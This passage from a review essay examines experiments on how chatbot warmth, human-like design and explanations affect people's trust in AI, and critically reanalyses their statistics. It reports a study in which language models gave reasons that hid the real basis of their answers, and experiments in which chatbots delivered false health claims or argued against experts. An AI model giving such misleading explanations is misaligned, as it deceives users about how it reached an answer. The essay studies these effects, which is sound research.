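*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 115 people, mostly students. Each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the model to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. For the other 57, the chatbot varied in cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). After every two exchanges, participants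 rated the chatbot on seven-point scales. The table shows how many points each step up added.

| | Trust: minimal to medium | Trust: medium to maximal | Human-likeness: minimal to medium | Human-likeness: medium to maximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.97 | 0.34 | not significant | not significant |
| Warmth | 0.54 | 0.06 (not significant) | 1.02 | 0.29 (not significant) |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.53 | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.33 | 0.04 (not significant) |
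| Affective empathy | not significant | not significant | 0.46 | 0.02 (not significant) |

Over the whole range, competence raised trust by 2.3 points and warmth raised it by 0.6. Warmth raised human-likeness by 1.3 points, while competence had no significant effect on it. So the qualities that made the chatbot seem human were largely not the ones that made people trust it. Affective empathy is the clearest case, because it made the chatbot seem more human and did nothing measurable for trust. (The paper also gives values of *d*, but calculates them in a way that makes them smaller than the usual kind, so the rating points are easier to compare.)

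Most of the effect of competence came between the minimal and medium levels, so it mostly reflects distrust of a chatbot that was obviously bad at its job, which commercial chatbots rarely are. Between medium and maximal competence, trust rose by only 0.34 points, less than it rose between a cold chatbot and a moderately warm one. The finding that competence matters about four times as much as warmth therefore depends on including a chatbot that few people would choose to use. Each participant also saw every version in their half of the experiment, which probably made the differences more noticeable than they would be to someone who uses a single chatbot.

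The effect of warmth on trust also levelled off, which may explain why Kadambi and colleagues found some effect while Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found none. If ordinary chatbots are already moderately warm, making them warmer should increase trust only a little. Two experiments described below give some evidence that they are. Participants rated neutral-toned chatbots 4.8 and 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, both above the midpoint.

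The topic of conversation made little difference in the results, although the paper's abstract reports that personal topics amplified the effects. Participants discussed biology, American history, healthy living or relationships, and no two topics differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

For medical chatbots, empathy may matter more. *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* cites experimental research in which empathic wording made a medical chatbot seem warmer, which raised people's trust in it and their intention to use it. The paper also includes a caveat about empathy that users find inauthentic.

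### A financial adviser called David

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, found that people who saw a chatbot as more human-like trusted it more, but that designing it to be more human-like did not significantly raise trust. They had 1,256 people, mostly Americans, ask a simulated chatbot how to invest their savings. Each of the chatbot's eight versions had a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, the name David or a code such as "bot#156", and a friendly, chatty writing style or a detached one.

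The chatbot's writing style had the largest effect on how human-like it seemed (*d* = 0.18), followed by its photograph (0.13). Its name had no effect (0.005). The fully human-like version seemed more human-like than the fully machine-like one (*d* = 0.35), but cognitive and affective trust did not differ significantly among the eight versions. People who found the chatbot more human-like still tended to trust it more, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust.

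Reani and colleagues infer that design affects trust indirectly, by changing how human-like the agent seems. If the whole correlation of 0.59 were causal, a design effect of 0.35 on human-likeness would raise affective trust by about 0.35 × 0.59, or 0.2. Reliably detecting a difference of that size takes almost 400 people per version, and the experiment had about 157, so it could have missed it. But the data would look the same if people who trusted the adviser for other reasons then described it as more human. Even if the whole correlation is causal, replacing a computer icon and a code with a face, a name and a friendly tone has a small effect on trust.

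Participants also rated how risky it would be to follow the advice. Those who saw the adviser as more human-like tended to have more cognitive trust in it, and those with more cognitive trust saw less risk. This pattern was strongest among people who said they knew little about finance. For them, each extra point of perceived human-likeness was associated with about 0.09 points less perceived risk (both out of 7). Among people who considered themselves knowledgeable, the pattern was weaker, and human-likeness was also separately associated with more perceived risk, so those who found the adviser more human-like saw somewhat more risk overall. According to the abstract, affective trust also lowered perceived risk, but in the results, people with more affective trust saw slightly more risk.

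These findings concern only the perceived risk of one recommendation. Participants invested no money, and the experiment did not test whether the advice was good. Still, the results suggest that the people least able to judge financial advice may be the most reassured by an adviser that seems human.

### False health claims from a conversational chatbot

In *Chat but Verify* (2026), an online experiment with 477 people, Liao and Sundar found that participants considered false information more credible when it came in a highly conversational style than in a less conversational one. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, participants believed that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose a prompt from a list and received an answer containing false information in one of the two styles. One answer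 claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

Liao and Sundar attribute this to what they call the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb, applied without much thought, that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A conversational style made people less likely to think of this rule, and those who weren't thinking of it trusted the chatbot more. On this account, the style can increase trust without anyone believing that the chatbot is a person or has feelings.

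People also hold the opposite rule of thumb, that machines are more objective and accurate than humans. This may be why people in the experiment by Logg and colleagues gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm. If a conversational style makes people think less about machines in general, it could weaken this favourable belief too. The style should then raise trust most where people doubt that a machine is suited to the task, as they may with health advice, and could even lower trust for tasks such as arithmetic. Liao and Sundar's experiment covered only health, so it doesn't test this.

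It also included only false answers. The conversational style might have made true answers more credible by the same amount, raising trust without changing how well people told true answers from false ones, or it might have helped weak claims most. These possibilities have different implications for design, and separating them requires an experiment in which the chatbot is sometimes right.

The second half of the study tested ways of encouraging people to check the chatbot's answers. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had to click a verification button before they could continue, a third group could choose whether to click one, and the rest had none of these tools. The icon alone did not help. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those with a choice did so. People who choose to check may already be more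 sceptical, which would make the optional button look more effective than it was. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to click it, but it would be harder to put into a real product, since few users would tolerate a compulsory check on every answer.

### Warmth when the chatbot is sometimes right

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, varied whether the chatbot was right. They asked 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered each question, three of them incorrectly. Half the participants saw neutral answers. The others saw the same answers rewritten in a warm style, which added emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the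 web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

The paper reports that people agreed more with the warm chatbot than with the neutral one when it was wrong (0.72 in log-odds, *p* = 0.030). For a person with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, this means a 67% chance of accepting one from the warm chatbot, with an interval from about 52% to 80%. The paper presents warmth as a cause of overreliance because the effect for right answers was not quite significant (*p* = 0.057). But that effect was practically the same size, at 0.66 in log-odds, which would raise the same person's chance of accepting a right answer from 50% to 66%.

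A better reading is that warmth made people somewhat more likely to accept whatever the chatbot told them, as one would expect from a decorative cue. That would not change how well users could tell right answers from wrong ones. Even this reading is uncertain, because the estimate fell to 0.47 and was not significant when the researchers analysed all the answers together. Their models also adjusted for opinions that participants gave after seeing the chatbot's answers, such as how hard they thought each question was for it. Warmth could have influenced those opinions, so the comparison is no longer purely between randomly assigned groups.

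Warmth had no significant effect on how accurately people answered. People could agree more with the chatbot's wrong answers without becoming much less accurate, because each question had four options and those who rejected a wrong answer often picked another wrong one.

Warmth also did not affect whether people checked the chatbot's answers. That depended mostly on the person: 82 participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more in general checked less and agreed more with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. Opening more web pages was not associated with better answers, whereas checking helped in Liao and Sundar's experiment. This is probably because this study used questions on which web sources conflict, and took the chatbot's wrong answers from misleading search results. Someone who checked could easily find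 a page that agreed with the mistake.

In another experiment by the same team, warmth made a chatbot less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the UK to decide on a budget for managing the risks of a flood barrier in a fictional city. Participants first read a recommendation from a group of experts and chose a budget. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant was either warm or neutral, and for some participants it related its arguments to their job, studies or hobbies. The arguments themselves were always the same.

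The neutral assistant without personal references lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or personal references alone reduced this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but the assistant with both was roughly as persuasive as the one with neither. The researchers suggest that emojis made the warm assistant seem less competent, or that praise made people suspect it was trying to persuade them, but they did not test either idea.

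Neither feature significantly changed how much people trusted the assistant or what they decided. In every group, a majority (54% to 60%) of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. Because the scenario had no correct answer, the result shows how strongly people responded to the assistant but not whether they were wrong to do so.

### Why the results differ

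| Experiment | What people judged | Effect of a warmer or more human-like manner |
|---|---|---|
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | How much money to entrust to a chatbot after small talk | None |
| Reani and colleagues | A financial adviser | No significant effect on stated trust |
| Liao and Sundar | A false health claim | More credible |
| Yazan and colleagues, factual questions | Answers that were wrong half the time | More agreement with wrong answers, and a similar but non-significant rise for right ones |
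| Yazan and colleagues, flood budget | Arguments against experts | Less persuasive, with no detectable effect on decisions |

A human-like manner had no effect on trust in the six-country experiment but made false health claims more credible in the health experiment. The difference may come from what participants stood to lose. Those in the six-country trust game could lose real points. Cancer treatment is a more serious subject than food, but participants in the health experiment were testing an assistant, not choosing their own treatment. People may be less careful about style when nothing depends on their answers, although the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that.

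The choice of measure probably matters more. Whether people send money to a chatbot depends on whether they expect it to share. A conversational style could easily leave that expectation unchanged and still affect whether they believe a health claim. Most research would miss such a difference. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies and found that 73% measured trust only by asking people about it, while 6% relied only on behaviour. Still, the measure can't be the whole explanation, because Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted the chatbot and its information, and found no overall increase.

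Their participants, though, were giving a general opinion of a chatbot that had talked to them about things like food, and had no particular claim to assess. In the health experiment and the six-question experiment, people had to decide whether to believe a specific answer that many of them could not judge for themselves. A pleasant manner can influence people most in that situation. In the flood experiment, people had an expert report and a set of counterarguments to weigh, and a warm tone did not make the assistant more convincing.

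The effect is harmful when the information is false, but the chatbot's style probably makes true information more believable too. Only one of the five experiments, the one with six factual questions, compared right and wrong answers, and warmth had nearly the same estimated effect on both. Participants did not know that the content was wrong, so these experiments measure whether people believe errors they have not noticed, not how they react to errors they notice.

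## Whether explaining a recommendation raises trust

Unlike a friendly manner, a stated reason might help users judge whether a recommendation is right. If a service says it recommended a film because of its director, a user who dislikes that director can ignore the recommendation. Explanations could therefore raise or lower trust depending on whether the system deserves it. Most of the early research addressed the simpler question of whether people accept more recommendations, or trust the system more, when it gives reasons.

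### Kinds of explanation

| Kind | Example | What a user could check |
|---|---|---|
| Similar users | "People whose ratings resemble yours gave this film 4.5 stars." | Very little, without seeing those people's ratings |
| Matching features | "This is a slow thriller set in Paris, like two films you rated highly." | Whether the film has those features, and whether they are why the user liked the other two |
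| Trade-offs | "This camera has the best zoom under $400, but a shorter battery life than most." | The published specifications |
| Confidence | "We are 80% sure that you will like this film." | Nothing from one film, but about 80% of such recommendations should succeed |
| Free-text reason | A chatbot writes that a short comedy would suit someone who has had a hard week. | The film's length and genre, but not whether this reason produced the recommendation |

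The reason a model gives for its answer may not be the real one, and fluent prose makes this easy to overlook. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, cite this work as a reason not to assume that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer.

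### Three experiments with recommender systems

Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000), in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, compared 21 explanations on the film website MovieLens. The site used the ratings of people with similar tastes to predict how much a person would like a film. The researchers showed 78 users a recommendation with each explanation and asked how likely they were to see the film, on a scale from 1 to 7. A bar chart that grouped similar users' ratings into good, middling and bad scored highest, averaging about 5.2. A statement that MovieLens had predicted the user's tastes correctly 80% of the time scored nearly as high.

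A poorly chosen explanation could be less persuasive than none. Recommendations with no extra information averaged about 4.5, and several explanations scored lower. The lowest, at about 3.9, gave only the film's average rating among all users.

These scores measure how attractive a recommendation seemed, not whether people trusted MovieLens or chose films they enjoyed. A second experiment, with 210 users, did not establish that explanations helped people choose better films. Even so, 86% of the users surveyed about the explanations wanted the site to add them.

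Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, write that research on shopping advisers shows explanations can strengthen trust in a system's recommendations. In one experiment they cite, Wang and Benbasat's *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce* (2007), 120 people used an online adviser to choose a digital camera. The experiment tested all eight combinations of three kinds of explanation, from none to all three. "How" explanations described the steps from the user's answers to the recommendation, "why" explanations gave the reason for each question the adviser asked, and trade-off explanations described compromises, such as a better zoom usually costing more.

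"How" explanations made the adviser seem more competent and more benevolent, "why" explanations made it seem more benevolent, and trade-off explanations made it seem more honest. The last result makes sense because a seller who only wanted to close a sale would have little reason to mention a drawback. But participants were giving first impressions of a new adviser and had no chance to find out whether the camera was a good choice, so the experiment can't show whether the added trust was deserved.

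In an experiment on art recommendations, however, explanations led people to accept more recommendations but not to trust the system more. In *The effects of transparency on trust* (2008), Cramer and colleagues had 60 people use one of three versions of a system that suggested artworks based on their ratings of other works. One gave no explanation, another explained why it had chosen each work, and the third showed how certain it was that the user would be interested. Showing this certainty affected neither acceptance nor trust.

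Explaining a recommendation can raise acceptance without raising trust because the explanation is mainly a reason to accept that one recommendation. Someone who learns that a painting shares a theme with three favourites has a reason to look at it, but has learned little about how good the system's other suggestions will be. The experiment was also small, with 20 people per version. At that size, the standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 on either side of an estimated *d*, so the experiment could easily have missed a medium effect on trust.

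### Ninety studies of explainability and trust

Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.22. (The paper's text also gives the correlation as 0.194.) The abstract calls the correlation moderate, but the results section calls it weak. Explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The correlation is equivalent to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations (*d*) between two groups of equal size.

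As in the research on robots, results varied widely around the average. About 78% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance (*I*²). Based on the paper's estimate of how much the true correlations vary, most should lie between about 0.01 and 0.37. The link between explainability and trust therefore ranges from almost nothing in some settings to nearly twice the average in others.

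The paper calls explainability the independent variable and concludes that it increases trust, but a correlation can't establish this. People who already trust a system may rate its other qualities more generously, including its explainability and human-likeness. People who are comfortable with technology may find systems easier to understand and also trust them more. Good recommendations may also increase trust directly while making the system's reasons more convincing.

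In a drone study by Abramson and colleagues, people who found the AI more explainable also thought more highly of its engineers' ability, benevolence and integrity. Explanations might improve all three opinions, but a generally favourable attitude to drones could too. To test whether explanations raise trust, researchers have to randomly assign people to receive the same recommendations with or without an explanation. The studies that Atf and Lewis pooled are too varied to settle this. A third of them measured trust through interviews or observation, and Atf and Lewis do not explain how they obtained comparable correlations from those.

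Their paper also describes a tool that Vienna residents helped to develop to estimate their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the tool's data and calculations, but the account did not noticeably change their experience or their intention to use the tool. They trusted it largely because researchers had made it, rather than a profit-seeking company.

Explanations may also fail to overcome a strong reason for distrust. Abramson and colleagues found 20 recent studies of explanations, which had mixed results. In one, about software that predicts where crime will occur, explanations did not improve trust. Its title quotes the view that "even explanations will not help" people trust a fundamentally biased system.

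### Clinicians who became more doubtful

Doctors and pharmacists often know enough to judge an explanation, so a poor one might reduce their trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) found only ten studies that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Five reported an increase, two reported that trust could rise or fall, and three found no effect, although the review's discussion counts one of those three as inconclusive.

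The two studies that found an effect in either direction came from one team, led by Naiseh. In the first, 16 physicians and pharmacists who prescribed cancer drugs talked through their use of several kinds of explanation, and eight took part in design sessions. They liked the idea of explanations but remained sceptical about the system's accuracy. Some skipped the explanations because they found them redundant, too complex or irrelevant to the case. Others misunderstood them or looked only for support for their existing views.

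The 41 practitioners in the second study found some explanations easier to understand than others, particularly comparisons with similar patients and accounts of what would have changed the recommendation, but they did not consider the system more technically competent as a result. Several said they would be reluctant to use the tool because understanding some of its decisions took so much effort. This is evidence that an explanation can discourage people from using a system, though not necessarily that it makes them think the system is less reliable.

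Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that complex or contradictory explanations can undermine trust. That is plausible, but the evidence is mostly from interviews, and the review gives no figure for how far trust fell. The evidence that explanations increase trust is not much better. One of the five positive results came from asking 295 physicians in Taiwan about AI in general. Those who saw its results as more explainable were more inclined to trust and use it, which is another correlation. In another study, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed. But people sometimes misjudge what changed their minds, and those who disagreed may not have trusted the system any less. A third study did not clearly report how many clinicians took part.

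The largest experiment in the review measured accuracy as well as confidence. Gaube and colleagues showed 223 physicians X-rays and diagnostic advice, with or without marks on the image that explained the advice. The marks made no meaningful difference to physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses, but physicians who were not radiologists diagnosed more accurately with them. Radiologists did not clearly improve.

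### Two routes from explanation to trust

An explanation could raise trust because the user checks the reason and finds it convincing. In that case, good reasons should raise trust and bad ones should lower it. Alternatively, the user may take the presence of any reason as a sign that the system is competent. Trust should then rise even if the reason is bad.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had an assistant give arguments for its advice when a user's trust was low and arguments against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% among laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. The approach makes sense only if users consider an explanation's content, because if they responded only to its presence, an argument against the advice would reassure them too. The 38% figure covers the whole approach, so it doesn't show how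 much of the improvement came from either kind of argument.

Giving people an explanation that contains no information tests the second route directly. The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which someone asked people who were about to use a photocopier to let them go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when given a real reason (being in a rush), and 93% agreed when given an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the favour was larger, the empty reason got 24% agreement, the same as no reason, while the real one got 42%.

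Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in AI in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype that recommended meals with real explanations, empty ones or none. An empty explanation might be that the system chose an item "because our algorithm calculated that it suits you". The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. But with only about ten people per group, the 95% confidence interval around a difference of zero runs from a *d* of about −0.9 to 0.9, so the real explanations could have raised trust much more without the experiment detecting it.

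In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with the help of a system's predictions. Highlighting words in the review made people more likely to follow the system, even when the words were chosen at random. Stating the system's accuracy also had this effect, even when the stated figure was 50%, no better than chance.

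Uninformative explanations do not always reassure people, though. In a 2019 experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people used a system that identified what was in a picture and highlighted the areas that supported its answer. When the highlighted areas made little sense to people, participants underestimated the system's accuracy. They evidently judged the system partly by its explanations, even though its answers were no worse.

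The results may differ because people could judge some explanations for themselves but not others. Anyone can see that a patch of sky is a poor reason for identifying a dog, but few people know which words indicate a fake hotel review. If so, users check a reason when they can and otherwise take its presence as reassurance, which would make empty explanations most persuasive to the people who most need real ones. The photocopier experiment suggests that the stakes also matter, and that an empty explanation may work better for a meal or a film than for an expensive purchase. No single experiment here varied both the user's knowledge and the stakes, so this account remains a guess.

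The clinicians in Naiseh's study don't clearly fit either route. They were experts, yet they were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, and the explanations did not help them identify the wrong ones. Their knowledge may have made little difference because some skipped the explanations or used them only to confirm a first opinion. Users who are able to check an explanation may also be too busy to do it.

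### Human-like and machine-like explanations

In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2023) asked people to estimate prison sentences in 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI model. The model was either accurate or inaccurate, and its explanations were either human-like or not.

On average, the type of explanation had no effect on trust in this experiment, which is the result Abramson and colleagues cite. The original paper also reports that human-like explanations increased trust in the accurate model. The lack of an overall effect suggests that these explanations had little effect on trust in the inaccurate model, or even slightly reduced it. People trusted the accurate model significantly more than the inaccurate one.

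If the finding holds up, human-like explanations widened the gap between trust in a good model and trust in a poor one. That would make trust better calibrated, whereas a warm tone seems to make right and wrong answers about equally acceptable. People may find it easier to follow reasoning that resembles their own, and so notice more readily whether it is sound. Another possibility is that human-like explanations raise expectations, which only the accurate model met. An effect that appears in only one of two conditions needs a larger sample to confirm than an overall effect, so this result needs replication before designers rely on it.

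### Whether an explanation justifies less checking

An explanation might raise trust without justifying it. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) consider when the increase would be justified. They define trust as relying on something with little or no checking of whether it has done its job properly. On their account, explainability fosters trust only if it gives the user good grounds to believe that the system is reliable and the user checks less because of that belief. A physician who stops checking because the software looks impressive does not meet this condition. Neither does one who has good grounds to believe that the software is reliable but stops checking only because a hospital rule forbids checking.

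Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations are unlikely to meet these conditions for a physician who uses a diagnostic system. The evidence that a system is reliable is its record on test cases, and explaining one diagnosis does not improve that record. A system that explains its diagnoses but has passed only a few tests needs at least as much checking as an unexplained one that has succeeded on many more, and more varied, cases. Developers can use explanations to find and fix faults, but the reason to trust the improved system is then its test results. Reading an explanation to decide whether to accept a diagnosis is also a way of checking the system, so a physician who uses explanations this way is checking it more, which on this definition means trusting it less.

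They think the argument works better for patients, who depend on a physician and an AI system working together. Suppose a dermatologist and a system disagree about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. Overruling the system seems unwise because it is more accurate than the dermatologist on average. But an explanation shows that it based its answer on parts of the image far from the lesion, which gives the dermatologist a good reason to overrule it in this case. If explanations regularly help physicians catch errors like this, the pair becomes more reliable and patients have grounds to trust it, although the system itself is no more accurate. The public can therefore trust AI only if it can rely on the people who use AI to question its answers. Patients can rarely find out how well a particular physician works with a particular system, so the fact that the system gives explanations may be one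 of the few useful signs they have.

The argument about physicians goes too far in one respect, because test results are a good guide only if future cases resemble the test cases. If all the cancerous lesions in the test images had a ruler beside them, a system that had learned to look for rulers would pass the tests but fail in clinics that don't use rulers. An explanation that highlighted the ruler would reveal the problem. A physician who has read a hundred explanations that all highlighted the lesion therefore has some evidence that the system will keep working in a new clinic, and could reasonably start to check less often.

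Ferrario and Loi anticipate this kind of objection and reply that explanations can increase later trust only by leading to a more reliable system, whose reliability independent tests must then confirm. This is a good reply if someone has tested the system thoroughly in conditions like those of the new clinic. Otherwise, the explanations may be some of the best evidence the physician has, if they accurately show what the system used to make its recommendation.

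The argument about patients depends on whether explanations help physicians recognize errors. Ferrario and Loi propose testing this experimentally by comparing the accuracy of physicians' decisions with and without explanations. If explanations mainly make physicians more willing to accept whatever the system recommends, as they seem to have done for the clinicians Naiseh studied, patients would have no more reason to trust the physician and system together, and possibly less.

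## How much an explanation should say

An explanation can help a physician catch an error only if it is detailed enough to reveal the error. Detail can also show users which factors a system uses and which it leaves out. But users who spend attention on reading an explanation may give less attention to the case they have to decide. Detail can also expose flaws, which lowers trust, sometimes justifiably. A long explanation may impress people who haven't judged its content, just as giving any reason at all can make a system seem competent. Adding detail could therefore raise or lower trust.

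### Students who expected a better grade

The best-known experiment on this subject began with a dispute in a university class, where some teaching assistants had graded more harshly than others. Students were relieved when the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, but became upset again when they saw their original and corrected grades side by side.

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, recreated this situation in an online course. Each student graded their own essay, and several classmates graded it too. An algorithm combined the classmates' grades and adjusted for how harsh and accurate each grader was. Students then saw their final grade with one of three explanations, assigned at random. The shortest was a single sentence that described the result only as the grade they had received from their peers. The middle version explained that a statistical procedure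 had adjusted the grade for graders' bias and accuracy. The fullest also showed the classmates' original grades and how the algorithm had adjusted them.

On the same page, students rated how well they understood the grading, how fair it was, how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the four ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6. He classed students as disappointed if the grade they had given themselves was more than two points higher than the grade they received.

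| Average trust (0 to 6) | Short explanation | Middle explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade about as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |
| Grade lower than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |

With the short and full explanations, disappointed students trusted the system much less than the others did (*d* of about 1 in both cases). With the middle explanation, the two groups trusted it equally.

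Kizilcec argues that people who get the result they expected have little reason to study an explanation, while disappointed people look for a justification. Describing a fair procedure can provide one, because people often accept a bad outcome if they think the process was fair. The original grades may have undone this effect by drawing attention back to the disappointing result or by confusing students, who said they understood the full version less well than the middle one. Students may also have seen how much their graders disagreed, which would be a good reason for doubt.

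The experiment was small. Kizilcec analysed 103 of the 120 students who took part, with 39, 34 and 30 in the three groups. The reported statistics imply that only about 20 students in the short group and 15 in the full group were disappointed. If about half of the middle group were too, their trust was higher than that of the disappointed students in the short group by a *d* of about 0.6 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.1 to 1.3). The fall in trust from the middle to the full version is somewhat clearer, at about 0.8 (0.1 to 1.6). So the data are fairly good evidence that showing the original grades lowered trust, but weaker evidence that the middle explanation produced more trust than the one-sentence version.

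The trust score also mixed trust with students' sense of understanding. Kizilcec did not check whether each student's grade was accurate, so it is unclear whether the disappointed students who trusted the system more were right to do so. The three versions differed in more than length. The middle one presented the adjustment as a remedy for unfair grading, and Kizilcec accepts that this reassurance may have been necessary for it to work.

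### Earlier attempts to show how a system works

Before chatbots could write fluent explanations, researchers often asked how much of a system's workings to reveal. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguished two ways an explanation can fall short. An explanation is unsound if it describes the system inaccurately, for example by attributing a recommendation to one feature of a song when the system used many. It is incomplete if it leaves things out, for example by showing only five of the fifteen similar listeners whose habits the system used.

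Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight songs chosen by a working music recommender, with paper sheets explaining the choices. After each song, a researcher asked them why they thought the system had recommended it. The sheets came in four versions: sound and complete, moderately sound and moderately complete, sound but incomplete, and complete but oversimplified.

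People given the fullest version, which was both sound and complete, achieved three of the four highest scores for understanding, while most of those given the moderate version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest version to overwhelm people and the moderate one to work best. The fullest version also earned the most trust, and the complete but oversimplified version received the three lowest trust ratings. One participant could not see why the system kept citing only loudness.

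That participant was right to be suspicious, because the recommender combined 100 sets of rules and the sheet reduced them to a single test. Lower trust in the oversimplified sheets was therefore better calibrated. But the trust score measured whether people believed the explanations, not whether they would depend on the recommender. Each version also had only four or five users. They studied the sheets in sessions of up to two hours while a researcher questioned them, which is more attention than most people would give a playlist.

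A much larger set of experiments found a drawback to showing people how a model works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with help from a simple formula. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant. Another used eight features. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only the price it produced.

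In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model's formula were better at predicting the model's output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its formula. Both groups would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted their model's prices.

The researchers then showed everyone a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, for which the formula gave an inflated price. People who could see how much the formula added per bathroom stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't see the formula, even though they had the information they needed to spot the mistake. The same happened in a second experiment with prices more typical of the rest of the United States.

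The difference disappeared in a third experiment, where participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In a fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't get the warning, those who saw the formula were again less likely to correct the price. Participants who got the warning corrected the price more on average, and the formula had no significant effect on them.

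Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula overloaded people with information. That may be why people made the worst estimates for ordinary apartments when they could see the eight-feature formula. Overload is a less convincing explanation for the missed mistakes, because two numbers are hardly too much information and the number of features had no strong effect on whether people corrected the price. More likely, people looked at the formula when they should have looked at the apartment. Seeing the arithmetic may also have made the price seem justified.

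### Longer explanations from a language model

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of explanation length more directly, with 301 people and three language models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini). Each person saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions covered academic subjects or trivia. The models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly, because the researchers included many that were hard for the models.

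In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. Those who judged academic questions were generally overconfident in the answers. The researchers also measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones, by calculating the chance that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect judgement gives 1. People scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about likely mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

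In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The third kind gave only the answer and a level of certainty, without reasons, in about nine words. The researchers also had the models express low, medium or high certainty, regardless of their actual confidence.

People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on this ability as if it had one. The scores were probably lower than in the first experiment because the stated certainty was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

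Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations superficially and treated length as a sign of accuracy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) similarly interprets length as a false sign of expertise. It also suggests that a fluent explanation may lead people to overestimate their own understanding, but the experiment does not test this.

The experiment also doesn't fully establish that length itself raised confidence, because the longer explanations contained more reasons as well as more words. People may have read those reasons carefully but lacked the knowledge to see which were bad. To isolate length, the researchers would have had to add words that contributed nothing to the argument. Either way, the extra text raised people's confidence in both right and wrong answers without helping them tell the two apart. Koch also cites an experiment by von Zahn and colleagues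 in which explanations did improve people's judgement of their own knowledge, because they showed people how their reasoning differed from the model's.

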